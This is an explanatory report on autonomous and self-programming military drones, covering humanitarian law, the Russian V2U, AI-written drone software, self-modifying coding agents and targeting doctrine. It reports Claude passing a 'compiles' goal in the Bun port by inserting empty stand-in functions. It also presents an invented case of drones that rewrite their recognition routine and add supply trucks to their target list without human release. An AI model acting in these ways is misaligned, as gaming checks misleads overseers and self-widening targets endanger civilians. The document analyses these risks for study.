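# Military drones that program themselves and choose strategic targets: law, oversight and control

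## Autonomous weapons and the law that applies to them

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets on its own once a person has activated it. The most discussed examples are small attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Each army jams the other's radio links, so a drone that does not need a link has an advantage.

A self-programming weapon would change its own code or learned parameters and use the changes without a person approving them. If it also decided which kinds of target to attack, and in what order, it would do work that programmers, military planners and pilots now do. No publicly known weapon does all this. There is evidence of drones that pick a single target on their own, though it is patchier than the headlines suggest.

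### From remote control to full autonomy

A person flies a remotely controlled drone over a radio link, watches its video and decides what to hit. Russia's Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike aircraft, works this way. Its maker, Kronshtadt, advertised artificial intelligence that would help the operator interpret the images, but Ukrainian specialists who examined captured Orions found little of the onboard computing that such software normally needs. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, therefore classes the Orion as a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance.

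The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, automates the last stretch of its flight. The operator marks a target on the screen. An onboard computer then tracks it in the camera image as a moving shape that stands out from the background, and steers the drone toward it. The attack continues even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. According to CSIS, the standard software does not sort objects into types, so it can follow a bus as easily as a tank. Ukrainian crews have a similar function, which they call target lock. In November 2025, as Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame recounts in Salon, a Ukrainian drone lost its operator's signal and still struck what was probably a Russian tank, which the operator had already selected.

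With a fully autonomous weapon, a person no longer chooses the specific target beforehand. Russia's V2U, for example, is a loitering munition, a drone that can search an area for a target and then crash into it. Its software detects objects in the camera image and picks one to attack. The person who launches such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where, according to an explainer by the Turkish news outlet Anews.

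Real operations do not always fit these levels neatly. An operator can choose a place and leave the software to pick the object there.

### Code, models and parameters

Code is a list of instructions that a programmer writes and another programmer can read, such as "if the battery runs low, descend." Nobody can write a usable list for recognising a truck from the air when it is raining and the truck is half hidden under a tree, so developers train a model to do it.

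A model of this kind is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns a picture into a label. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and there are often millions of them. They start out random, so the first labels are meaningless. The developers run labelled pictures through the model, and after each batch a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the model's answers closer to the correct labels. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* mentions thousands of images and broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". When the results are good enough, the developers normally fix the parameters and copy the model onto the drone. An engineer who opens the file sees only numbers, so someone has to test the model on pictures of snow-covered ambulances to find out how it labels them.

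The V2U reportedly runs a model of the type YOLOv5, which is freely available and finds objects in images. A model like this turns a camera frame into a target roughly as follows:

1. The camera delivers a frame, which to the computer is a grid of brightness and colour values.
2. The model converts the grid into a set of boxes, each with a category and a score between 0 and 1.
3. Ordinary code throws away the boxes with low scores and those whose category is not on the target list.
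4. If several boxes remain, more code picks one, for instance the largest or the one with the highest score.
5. A tracking program follows that box from frame to frame while the autopilot steers toward it.

People set the list and the cut-off score in advance. A lower cut-off gives a drone that overlooks fewer trucks and dives at more things that are not trucks. The score itself measures how well a patch of the image fits what the model learned in training. It carries no information about who is driving. (CSIS describes the V2U's recognition as working by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is odd, because a YOLO model puts a category on everything it finds.)

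A drone that uses a camera to find its way to coordinates a person entered has not selected a target. It can navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored terrain images. Tomahawk cruise missiles already had a version of this technology in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes.

### Three rules and one fuel truck

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what the parties may attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out its rules on attacks most fully. These rules make no exception for autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone crew wants to destroy an army fuel truck that has stopped at a roadside filling station.

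The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A truck carrying diesel to a tank battalion is a military objective, but a civilian tanker of the same make is not, and the two may look identical from 300 metres up. Similarly, a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, but a model trained on the category "person" will mark him just as it marks a soldier who is still fighting.

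Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The crew must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Suppose six civilians are queuing at the pumps. Destroying the truck would bring a considerable military advantage if it is about to fuel tonight's assault, but very little if it is driving home empty. The camera picture is the same in both cases, so the crew needs other information to judge whether the attack is proportionate.

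The rule on precautions in attack requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. Here the crew could wait ten minutes until the truck is back on an empty road.

How much of this a crew can do depends on the level of autonomy. With remote control, they can call off the attack until the last second. With target lock, they have at least looked at the truck and the station before the link fails. With a drone like the V2U, they must make every judgement before launch, about a scene they have not seen, and set limits on area, time and target type to cover what they can't foresee.

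Whether that is enough is disputed. Gerald Mako argues in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that IHL requires human judgement in applying all three rules and that fast data processing cannot replace it. The Protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which plainly means people but doesn't specify how long before the explosion they may decide. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, warns that users who struggle to foresee and limit a weapon's effects will also struggle to comply with the rules that protect civilians. This seems the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on any theory of what a machine can judge.

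### The treaty talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols to the convention cover particular kinds of weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accept it.

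The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that a hundred others support. This gives the most leverage to states that are content with no new rule. Requiring consensus also serves a purpose, because a protocol not joined by the states whose armies build the weapons would restrain few of them.

The Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules and submits them to the parties, but its texts are not law. Despite its name, the Group consists mostly of state delegations, which include diplomats and military lawyers. The phrase "human judgement and control", which describes the role people must keep in the use of these weapons, comes from this forum.

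### What had reached the battlefield by late 2026

Most public information about the V2U, a Russian drone, originates with HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, and so comes from one side of the war. In June 2025, HUR disclosed the drone's parts on a Ukrainian portal called War&Sanctions. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR's central claim, that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The computer inside was a Jetson Orin, a module from the American chip company Nvidia. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) reports further observations by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who later became a presidential adviser, including a laser sensor that may help the drone follow the terrain.

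The best evidence of the V2U's autonomy is its hardware. According to CSIS, the V2Us that the Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody steered them after launch. This does not show that they selected targets, since a drone without a radio can also fly to fixed coordinates. The evidence for target selection is the reported recognition software and the drones' behaviour in the air, which is hard to interpret. In the most striking episode, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route near a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked one after another or together. CSIS interprets this as a decision by the group of drones, but it happened before the modems disappeared, so an operator could have ordered the detour. In its summary, CSIS says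 that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which is about the right level of confidence.

A strike on 6 July 2026 is better documented and shows less autonomy. A Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises the findings of The New York Times. Operators sent the drone to the station. On the final approach, the software picked the aim point, apparently propane tanks, but it failed to steer around a building and the drone never reached them. The facts in one article contradict its headline's claim that the drone was "guided entirely by AI".

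The software makes this case valuable. Investigators found unencrypted data on a Jetson module, including terrain images and code that listed the categories of object to recognise and attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the readable code was in the wreckage of that drone, while The Insider says the modules came from other Russian drones. In either case, the list of target categories is far better evidence of autonomous selection than the module itself. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the module, but the part costs a few hundred dollars and is widely used in civilian robots.

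By autumn 2026, Beskrestnov was claiming that Ukrainian forces detected dozens of self-targeting Molniya drones around Zaporizhzhia every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. The claim so far rests on this one official's statement, but if he is right, a mass-produced drone that used to need a person to mark its target no longer does.

The Ukrainian case has had more publicity but rests on less evidence. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published Matthew Sparkes's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), and the later reports of the test trace back to it. Sparkes's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that around mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator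 mode", with orders to destroy whatever they met. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." There was no video link. The reported result, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", was based on what piloted drones found when they inspected the area afterwards.

No published recording shows the attack, and the link between the drones and the deaths is inferred from a later look at a stretch of front where people were also dying from many other causes. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the claim, since he sells drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes both facts but also calls his statement a confirmation. McAuliffe adds in Salon that some reports describe the drones as preprogrammed,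 in which case they may not have selected any targets. The test may well have happened as Kokhanovskyy describes, but his account is the only public evidence for it.

In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, claimed that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses them itself and has no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said that the drone was not in mass production. His claim is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position, as reported by Small Wars Journal, that it does not field such systems.

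Drones with autonomous functions of any kind still seem to be a small share of the millions that both sides have launched. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, people remain largely in control of the systems now deployed.

### Choosing a target is not reprogramming

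Even if all these claims are true, they describe drones that use a model, and using a model does not change it. The V2U's software picks a target from each new picture, much as a calculator gives a new answer to each new sum. The published examinations contain no evidence that a V2U altered its own code or parameters.

People still modify these drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that drones with learned models need someone to modify and retrain those models before they can cope with new or complex surroundings. Engineers also made the changes to the V2U between summer and winter 2025. They removed the modem and, for a reconnaissance version, replaced the warhead with batteries and added a parachute.

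A drone could also program itself without being an autonomous weapon. For example, it could rewrite its own flight software every night, with nobody checking the result, while a pilot still chose each target by hand.

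## What it means for a weapon to program itself

Classifying a change to a weapon's software requires knowing who wrote it and who released it, that is, who decided that the changed software could go into operation. A weapon programs itself when it does both, with no person in between. For example, a drone programs itself if it rewrites its flight software every night and starts using the new version without anyone checking it. If an engineer tested each new version in the morning and decided whether to install it, the drone would no longer program itself, even if the code were the same.

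Writing software here includes training a model, so a training program writes a retrained model, using pictures that somebody chose. The weapon system includes computers on the ground as well as the aircraft, so it programs itself if a computer at headquarters rewrites the drones' software and sends it to them without human approval. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the definition by moving the computer off the aircraft.

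Whether a weapon programs itself depends more on who approves its software for use than on who or what wrote it. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into instructions for a processor, have produced most machine code for decades, and hardly anyone reads it. Nobody considers a missile that runs compiled code self-programming, because people test the missile and decide whether to put it into service.

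The table lists six degrees of self-modification, roughly from the most human involvement to the least.

| Degree | Who writes the change | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code, installed before flight | An AI model, at a person's request | A person |
| Retraining between missions | A training program, with pictures that people choose | A person |
| Automatic updates across a fleet | A training program or an AI model | An automatic test |
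| Online learning in flight | The drone's own software | Nobody |
| Planning at run time | An AI model, which writes new instructions but leaves the underlying software alone | A person for the first plan, often nobody for later changes |
| Rewriting of the targeting function, goal or limits | The weapon system | The weapon system |

### AI-written code that people release

Peter Burke, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had commercial AI models write the control software for a small drone, and then flew it. His August 2025 paper, *Robot builds a robot's brain*, led to headlines about drones that program themselves.

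The lowest layer of a drone's software is the firmware, which drives the motors and keeps the aircraft level. Burke used ArduPilot, a free firmware of about a million lines written by people. Some drones also have a top layer that avoids obstacles and finds a route to a goal. The AI models wrote the layer in between, a control station that shows the drone on a map and passes on commands such as take off, land or fly to this point. A control station normally runs on a laptop on the ground, but this one could also run aboard the drone on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer. The pilot then used it through a web page in a browser.

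The work began with short requests to Claude, the AI model from the American company Anthropic. The first was for a program to make the drone take off and hover at 50 feet. Later ones were for a web page with a take-off button and a map. Claude also offered features that nobody had requested, including a geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross. After about a dozen requests, the conversation reached its maximum length and the project stalled. It resumed in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5, which could take in five times as much text. When the program failed, Burke pasted the error message into the chat and asked for a fix rather than looking for the fault in the code himself. In the last two of the four stages, he used programming tools in which the models edit many files directly, and he switched models when one kept failing at the same task.

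The resulting program has about 10,000 lines of code. The models chose its structure without guidance, and Burke says he would have chosen the same one. He estimates that the work took about 100 person-hours, much of it spent waiting for the models to answer. He estimates that a very similar program, which mostly students wrote over four years, took 2,000 hours.

That twentyfold saving is probably an overestimate. The 2,000 hours are based on course credits, at nine hours per student per week, and the students were learning as they worked. Burke also knew exactly what he wanted by the time he started again with AI. But even a fivefold saving would be large.

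Burke describes the flight tests as "flawless, with a few bugs". Once, the map did not show the drone's new position, and another time the drone did not take off when commanded. In the successful flights, the drone armed its motors, took off, flew to a point on the map and returned, and the pilot triggered each step from the web page. The pilot's connection was stable up to 100 metres, the greatest distance tested.

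He considers it dangerous to fly a drone on AI-written code that no person has checked, so he flew over a large field with no people in it, set a strict geofence in the software, and kept an ordinary remote control on standby. The remote control was probably the most valuable precaution in flight, because a pilot could use it even if the AI-written program failed completely. He did not need it during the final flights.

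The drone described in Digital Watch's *Scientists use AI to teach drones to program themselves* hosted its control station in flight, which is new, but AI models had written the program beforehand. A person had prompted them, installed the code and tested it on a bench. The article is therefore wrong to say that the drone "generates its command centre mid-flight". The program did not change in the air or choose any targets, and the drone carried no weapon. Burke is partly to blame for the confusion, since his paper opens with the *Terminator* films and says that a robot built a robot's brain. His statement that no human wrote a single line is true of the program's 10,000 lines but not of the firmware beneath them.

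AI wrote this software, and a person released it after trying it out but without reading the code, so the human review was limited. An army could meet the same standard by having a sergeant press "install".

### From ten thousand lines to half a million

Burke thought the models of mid-2025 could handle about 10,000 lines of code at most. They managed small changes, such as the colour of a button, but struggled when a change affected how information moved through many files. He cited a test in which one Claude model's success rate at programming tasks fell from 29% to 3% as its input grew eightfold. He thought AI could not yet write a million-line program like ArduPilot from scratch.

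A year later, a much larger project succeeded. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. Bun is a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he is not a neutral source. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new code is in use, having found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

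At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on separate pieces of the program, so no single copy had to process all of it at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. At list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

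This does not quite refute Burke, because porting a program is easier than writing one from scratch. The old code already defined what Bun should do in every situation, including the oddities that users rely on. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked regardless of the program's language, so the models could find out at any time whether the new version behaved like the old one. Someone starting from scratch has to decide what the program should do and how to test whether it does that.

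Even with this help, the port introduced 19 known faults. One came from a line that did necessary work inside a check. In Zig, the check always runs, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so the work was not done there. The developers' own test version still ran correctly. Earlier, Sumner had asked for code that would compile, meaning that the computer would accept it as valid. Claude did this partly by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed only because he was reading the output, and the stand-ins stopped appearing after he changed the reviewers' instructions.

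ArduPilot might now be a candidate for the same treatment, since it has existing code and a mature simulator. A routine for recognising a missile launcher under a new disguise is a harder case, however short the routine, because there is no original code to translate and nobody has a set of correctly labelled pictures.

People also released the new Bun. Sumner read much but not all of the code, ran further tests and merged it himself.

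### Retraining, fleet updates and learning in flight

In retraining between missions, engineers train the model further on pictures the drones have recorded and test it before putting it back on the drones. Scout AI, a Californian company that builds AI for military vehicles, follows a similar cycle. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that its engineers review spoken notes from field tests alongside the matching video and vehicle data. The company's technology chief, Collin Otis, says the tool they use for this shortens the cycle of collecting data, training and testing "without compromising safety". That may be true on a test range, but in a war where the enemy changes its camouflage every week, testing is the step a hurried unit can most easily skip.

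A mobile phone that installs new software overnight does not program itself, because engineers at the manufacturer have normally approved the update. Suppose instead that a server collects pictures from every drone in a fleet, retrains the model, and sends it to the drones if it labels at least 95% of a set of test pictures correctly. People chose the 95% threshold, perhaps a year ago, but nobody examines the new model.

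An army could not convincingly argue that whoever set the threshold approved every model that passes it. The officer who set it knew nothing about the particular change, and a model can label 96% of the test set correctly while getting every ambulance wrong, if few of the pictures show ambulances. A faulty update would also reach every drone at once, so no drone with the old software would be left to reveal the fault by comparison.

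With online learning, the parameters change during the flight. A drone might adjust its recognition model to fog or to a type of camouflage net that was missing from the training pictures. The main difficulty is that nobody is there to supply the correct labels, so the software has to get them in some other way.

One fairly reliable way for the software to label new examples is to follow an object. If the model recognises a launcher from the side and the camera keeps it in view while the drone circles, the software can label the view from behind as a launcher too. A riskier method is to treat the model's confident answers as correct. Suppose it mistakes a combine harvester for a launcher with a score of 0.9. The software adds the harvester to its examples of launchers and adjusts the parameters, so the next harvester scores 0.95 as a launcher, and nothing in this loop would reveal the mistake.

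Online learning can also damage abilities the model already had. The model uses the same parameters for every category, so an adjustment that helps it recognize camouflage nets may make it worse at telling a soldier from a farmer. If the drone then destroys itself in an attack, the altered parameters may be lost, leaving investigators with only the version it had at takeoff.

Whether learning in flight is alarming depends on which part of the software changes. A flight controller can adjust its settings after a propeller chips, so that the drone keeps flying straight. If those settings are learned parameters, the drone counts as self-programming under the definition used here, but few people would object. A weapon that extends its own functions in ways its users did not expect is more alarming, and is close to what China calls "evolution" in the Geneva talks.

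### Scout AI's strike test

Scout AI's best-known demonstration took place at an undisclosed site in central California. According to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, the company's system, Fury Orchestrator, received a command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models with around 10 billion parameters, which ran on a ground vehicle and on drones. The smaller models issued commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones. One of them found the target, an unarmed truck, flew into it and set off an explosive charge.

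Descriptions of the human role differ. Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention". A later funding announcement in Intelligence Community News calls it a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". However, in a statement of 18 February 2026, Scout AI (2026) says that Fury drew up a plan and submitted it to the commander for approval before acting, and that an operator supervised the mission. All three accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan and then let Fury carry it out, though the funding announcement leaves out the approval.

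The degree of self-modification the test reached depends on what the models wrote. Scout AI says that Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and then produces instructions in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. An instruction might contain the command "fly to", two coordinates and an altitude. The vehicle's own software can already fly to coordinates, and the instruction only specifies where to go. According to the company, Fury does this "without modifying underlying flight controllers, mobility stacks, or autonomy software".

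According to that account, the test involved only planning at run time. The models wrote new instructions for each machine but didn't write new code for the machines' underlying software, and there is no report that any model's parameters changed during the mission. Fury isn't a self-programming weapon in the sense used here.

The planner does raise a problem of release, though. The commander approved the original plan, but Scout AI also says that Fury adjusts the plan as the situation changes. When one drone spotted the truck, for instance, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps "autonomously". The company does not say that anyone approved each of these new instructions. How much this matters depends on which commands the vehicles accept. If they accept only "fly to", "observe" and "return", the planner can combine them in unexpected ways but can't introduce a new kind of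 target. But if they also accept "attack anything that matches this description", the planner can change the targets without changing the drone's code.

The evidence comes almost entirely from the company, which has an interest in making the system look capable. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* centres on the company's video of the strike. Hitting one truck on a test range is also weak evidence of performance in combat. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, told reporters that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. Jacobs reports that the company expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment. According to OODA Loop, the company plans to use Fury for logistics first and for autonomous weapons soon afterwards.

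### Agents that rewrite their own code

Civilian researchers have gone further with self-programming than any weapon maker is known to have. They work with agents, programs in which an AI model uses tools such as a file editor to carry out a task in several steps. Some of these agents can edit their own code.

The idea has its roots in the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. The machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will be an improvement. Such a proof would be an excellent safeguard, but in practice nobody can produce one for a useful program. Even an extra tool may help an agent or confuse it, and the only way to find out is to try it.

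Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple programming agent, which can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of all its working descendants. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Select a parent from the archive, with a preference for agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the records of its own test runs and propose an improvement.
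3. Have it make that improvement in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Give the new agent 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents was useful. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score, but later descendants scored higher than every earlier agent.

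After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying AI model stayed the same, and the improvements came from better tools and methods. For example, the original agent could only overwrite a whole file, while an improved agent could replace a few words in it. Another improvement was to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

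The Polyglot result also shows why a system's own test scores need some scepticism. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose 24 percentage points, from 14% to 38%, but on the full benchmark it rose only 16.5 points. If a program tries many changes and keeps whichever does best on a small test, some of the apparent gain will be luck. Much of the gain was real, however. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having used it during development. When Zhang and colleagues gave that agent a newer AI model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19% for the original agent with the same model.

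For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the answer to both questions about self-programming is yes, at least in the laboratory. Its agents wrote the changes, and an automatic test determined which versions were kept. But it could not alter the AI model's parameters, the rules for choosing parent versions or the tests. Zhang and colleagues ran it in a sandbox (an isolated environment from which a program cannot affect other systems), recorded every change and did not deploy the resulting agents.

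Related systems can change more of their own parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. This is the closest software equivalent to a drone that modifies itself in flight. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. It reports that this brought gains in more than one field.

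The method's success in programming does not show that a drone could improve its targeting in the same way. Programming suits the method because a test takes minutes and gives a clear result, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Even so, one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A drone cannot attack 200 vehicles to learn which of them were launchers. It could practise in a simulator, but the simulator would contain only the disguises that somebody had thought of.

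A drone could still rewrite its software badly, which takes much less than rewriting it well. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that changes itself to raise a score may acquire weaknesses the score does not measure, and that these weaknesses may grow with each generation. One remedy they suggest exploring is a part that can check and stop the rest of the system but that the system cannot modify.

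### Twenty drones and the disguised launchers

A weapon at the far end of the scale rewrites its own targeting function, goal or limits. The targeting function is the software that identifies targets in camera images. The goal is what the system tries to achieve, such as destroying as many launchers as possible. The limits are the restrictions people set for the mission, including its area, duration and permitted types of target. No publicly known weapon changes any of these by itself. The following case is invented, but each step resembles something that software already does elsewhere.

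A commander orders twenty armed drones to disable the air defences in a marked area over the next 48 hours. The target list has two categories, missile launchers and radars. The drones can exchange data with each other, and they carry an AI model that can write code. Enemy jamming soon cuts their connection to headquarters.

The drones destroy several launchers on the first day. The enemy then covers the remaining ones with wooden frames and tarpaulins so that they look like cargo trucks from the air. The drones' recognition model no longer detects them. That evening, one of the drones films what looks like a cargo truck firing a missile.

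The system labels its recordings of that vehicle as pictures of a launcher. They show that the vehicle had lowered four steel legs to steady itself and that its rear was unusually warm, so the system writes a new recognition routine that looks for a truck with these two features. It tests the routine on the recordings in its memory. The routine finds every known launcher and raises no false alarms, and the system then loads it onto all twenty drones. Nobody at headquarters knows about the change, and the drones continue without being retested.

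The target list still contains only launchers and radars, so the system has formally stayed within its limits. But a truck-mounted crane also stands on steel legs and may have a warm engine at the back. The recordings contained no cranes, so the test raised no false alarms. The drones may now attack a crane at a building site and record it as a strike on a launcher.

On the second day, the drones find fewer launchers, although missiles keep coming. The system calculates that the launchers will stop firing if they run out of ammunition, and adds a third category, supply trucks, to its target list. This serves the order to disable the air defences, but the commander never decided to attack supply trucks. Some trucks in the area carry missiles, while others belong to a civilian haulage company and carry food.

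The new recognition routine may be hundreds of lines long, while the change to the target list could be a single word in a file. Whether the system can add that word depends mostly on whether its designers let the code-writing model edit the file.

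## Tactical and strategic target decisions

The system in the twenty-drone case picked individual launchers to attack and added supply trucks to its target list. In an army, different people make these two kinds of decision at different stages of a long process.

### From a political aim to a single strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) divides the American armed forces' targeting method into six phases. The table applies these phases to an invented case in which a government wants to stop enemy bombers from attacking its ports.

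| Phase | What happens | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | The government orders an end to the raids. The commander sets the objective of grounding half the bombers within a month. | Political leaders, then the commander |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts study how the bombers operate and propose parked aircraft, missile stores and fuel depots, in that order. | Staff propose and check, and the commander sets the priorities |
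| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners compare missiles with drones and estimate the harm to a village beside the runway. | Specialist staff |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves a ranked list and assigns one airfield to a drone unit. | The commander |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The unit plans the flights. A pilot identifies a bomber and attacks it. | The unit's officers and the pilot |
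| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts count the wrecks in satellite pictures and advise whether to attack again. | Staff advise, and the commander decides |

The last phase feeds into the next round of planning, and in a long war all six run at once for different targets.

Armies also attack things that nobody planned to attack. An older edition of the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* separates planned targets from "targets of opportunity", which include objects that nobody expected to find. These still go through the targeting process, but faster, sometimes within minutes. Allies disagree about when somebody must confirm that an object is what the attacker thinks it is, a step called positive identification. In its reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy holds that this step is always required in the fifth phase only for targets that come up at short notice, such as a truck. A planned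 target such as an airfield would not need a second identification on the day of the attack.

A no-strike list names what forces must not attack. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, decides what goes on the list. Germany insisted on putting on record that some entries are there for policy reasons, so attacking them does not always break the law. For example, a dam might be listed because the law protects it, and a television tower because the governments want to negotiate with its owners.

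A tactical target decision is the choice of which object to attack, and when, within a target category and area already set. In the table, the pilot makes this kind of decision. A strategic target decision is the choice of which categories to attack, in what priority and for what wider effect, or whether to begin or widen attacks. The government and the commander make these decisions, mostly in phases one, two and four. Ranking fuel depots below missile stores counts as strategic here because it determines the purpose of the attacks, though many officers would call it "operational", a level between the tactical and the strategic.

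### Radars, ranked vehicles and parked bombers

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition on sale since the 1990s, makes only tactical target decisions. Its crew chooses an area and loads a library of radar signals. The drone circles there for hours, and when it receives a signal that matches one in the library, it dives at the transmitter. People have already decided which types of radar are worth destroying and where to look for them.

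*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) places such anti-radar weapons in its most constrained class of autonomous weapon, along with anti-ship missiles that can pick one vessel out of a group. These weapons make the final choice of target, but only within narrow parameters that people have set. The Harpy also has an easier task than a drone with a camera, because it can detect an air-defence radar by its transmissions. On camera, a truck carrying missiles looks much like one carrying food.

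A Swedish test in January 2026, known as ALMA, comes closer to the line between tactical and strategic decisions because the drone had different kinds of target to choose from. It picked one and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). The software company Scaleout describes what may be the same test in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), though it doesn't use the name ALMA. In that test, a drone flew over Karlskoga looking for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The drone's equipment, which included a small Jetson Orin computer and a YOLO model, resembles that of the Russian V2U.

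The software recorded every vehicle it detected, scored each one with a weighted formula, and steered toward the one with the highest score. Scaleout says the ranking changes as new vehicles come into view, so the drone can switch to a higher-scoring target without asking anybody. If the chosen vehicle disappears behind trees, the drone flies to the vehicle's last known position and looks again. The company reports that these position estimates were within one or two metres of the true position, and that no operator took part in the pursuit. This is the maker's account of its own product, and it does not give the number of flights or failures.

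Ranking launchers above radars is a strategic target decision. The company calls the criteria "mission-configurable", which suggests that people set them before take-off and the drone only applied them. American military staffs also rank targets. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff covers "target value analysis" and the "high-payoff target list", which names the targets whose loss would help the commander most.

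Whoever sets the target values may still not foresee which target the drone will attack. For example, radar vehicles might be worth 10 points and launchers 8, with the software multiplying each value by the recognition score. A radar vehicle half buried in snow gets 10 × 0.6 = 6, while a launcher in the open gets 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. The drone attacks the launcher, although the commander ranked radars first. That may well be the better choice, but the commander should know before the flight that it can happen. If the software also adjusted the 10 and the 8 on its own, it would be making the strategic decision.

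Scaleout also offers the automatic fleet updates described earlier. Each ground station retrains the recognition model on its own unit's recordings. The system merges the changes into a common model and can send new versions to whole swarms "without manual intervention". The company does not claim that the model changed during the Swedish test, and a new recognition model would not change the weights. Even so, Scaleout now advertises in-flight target ranking and automatic model updates as parts of the same system, which is closer to this report's subject than anything known from the war in Ukraine.

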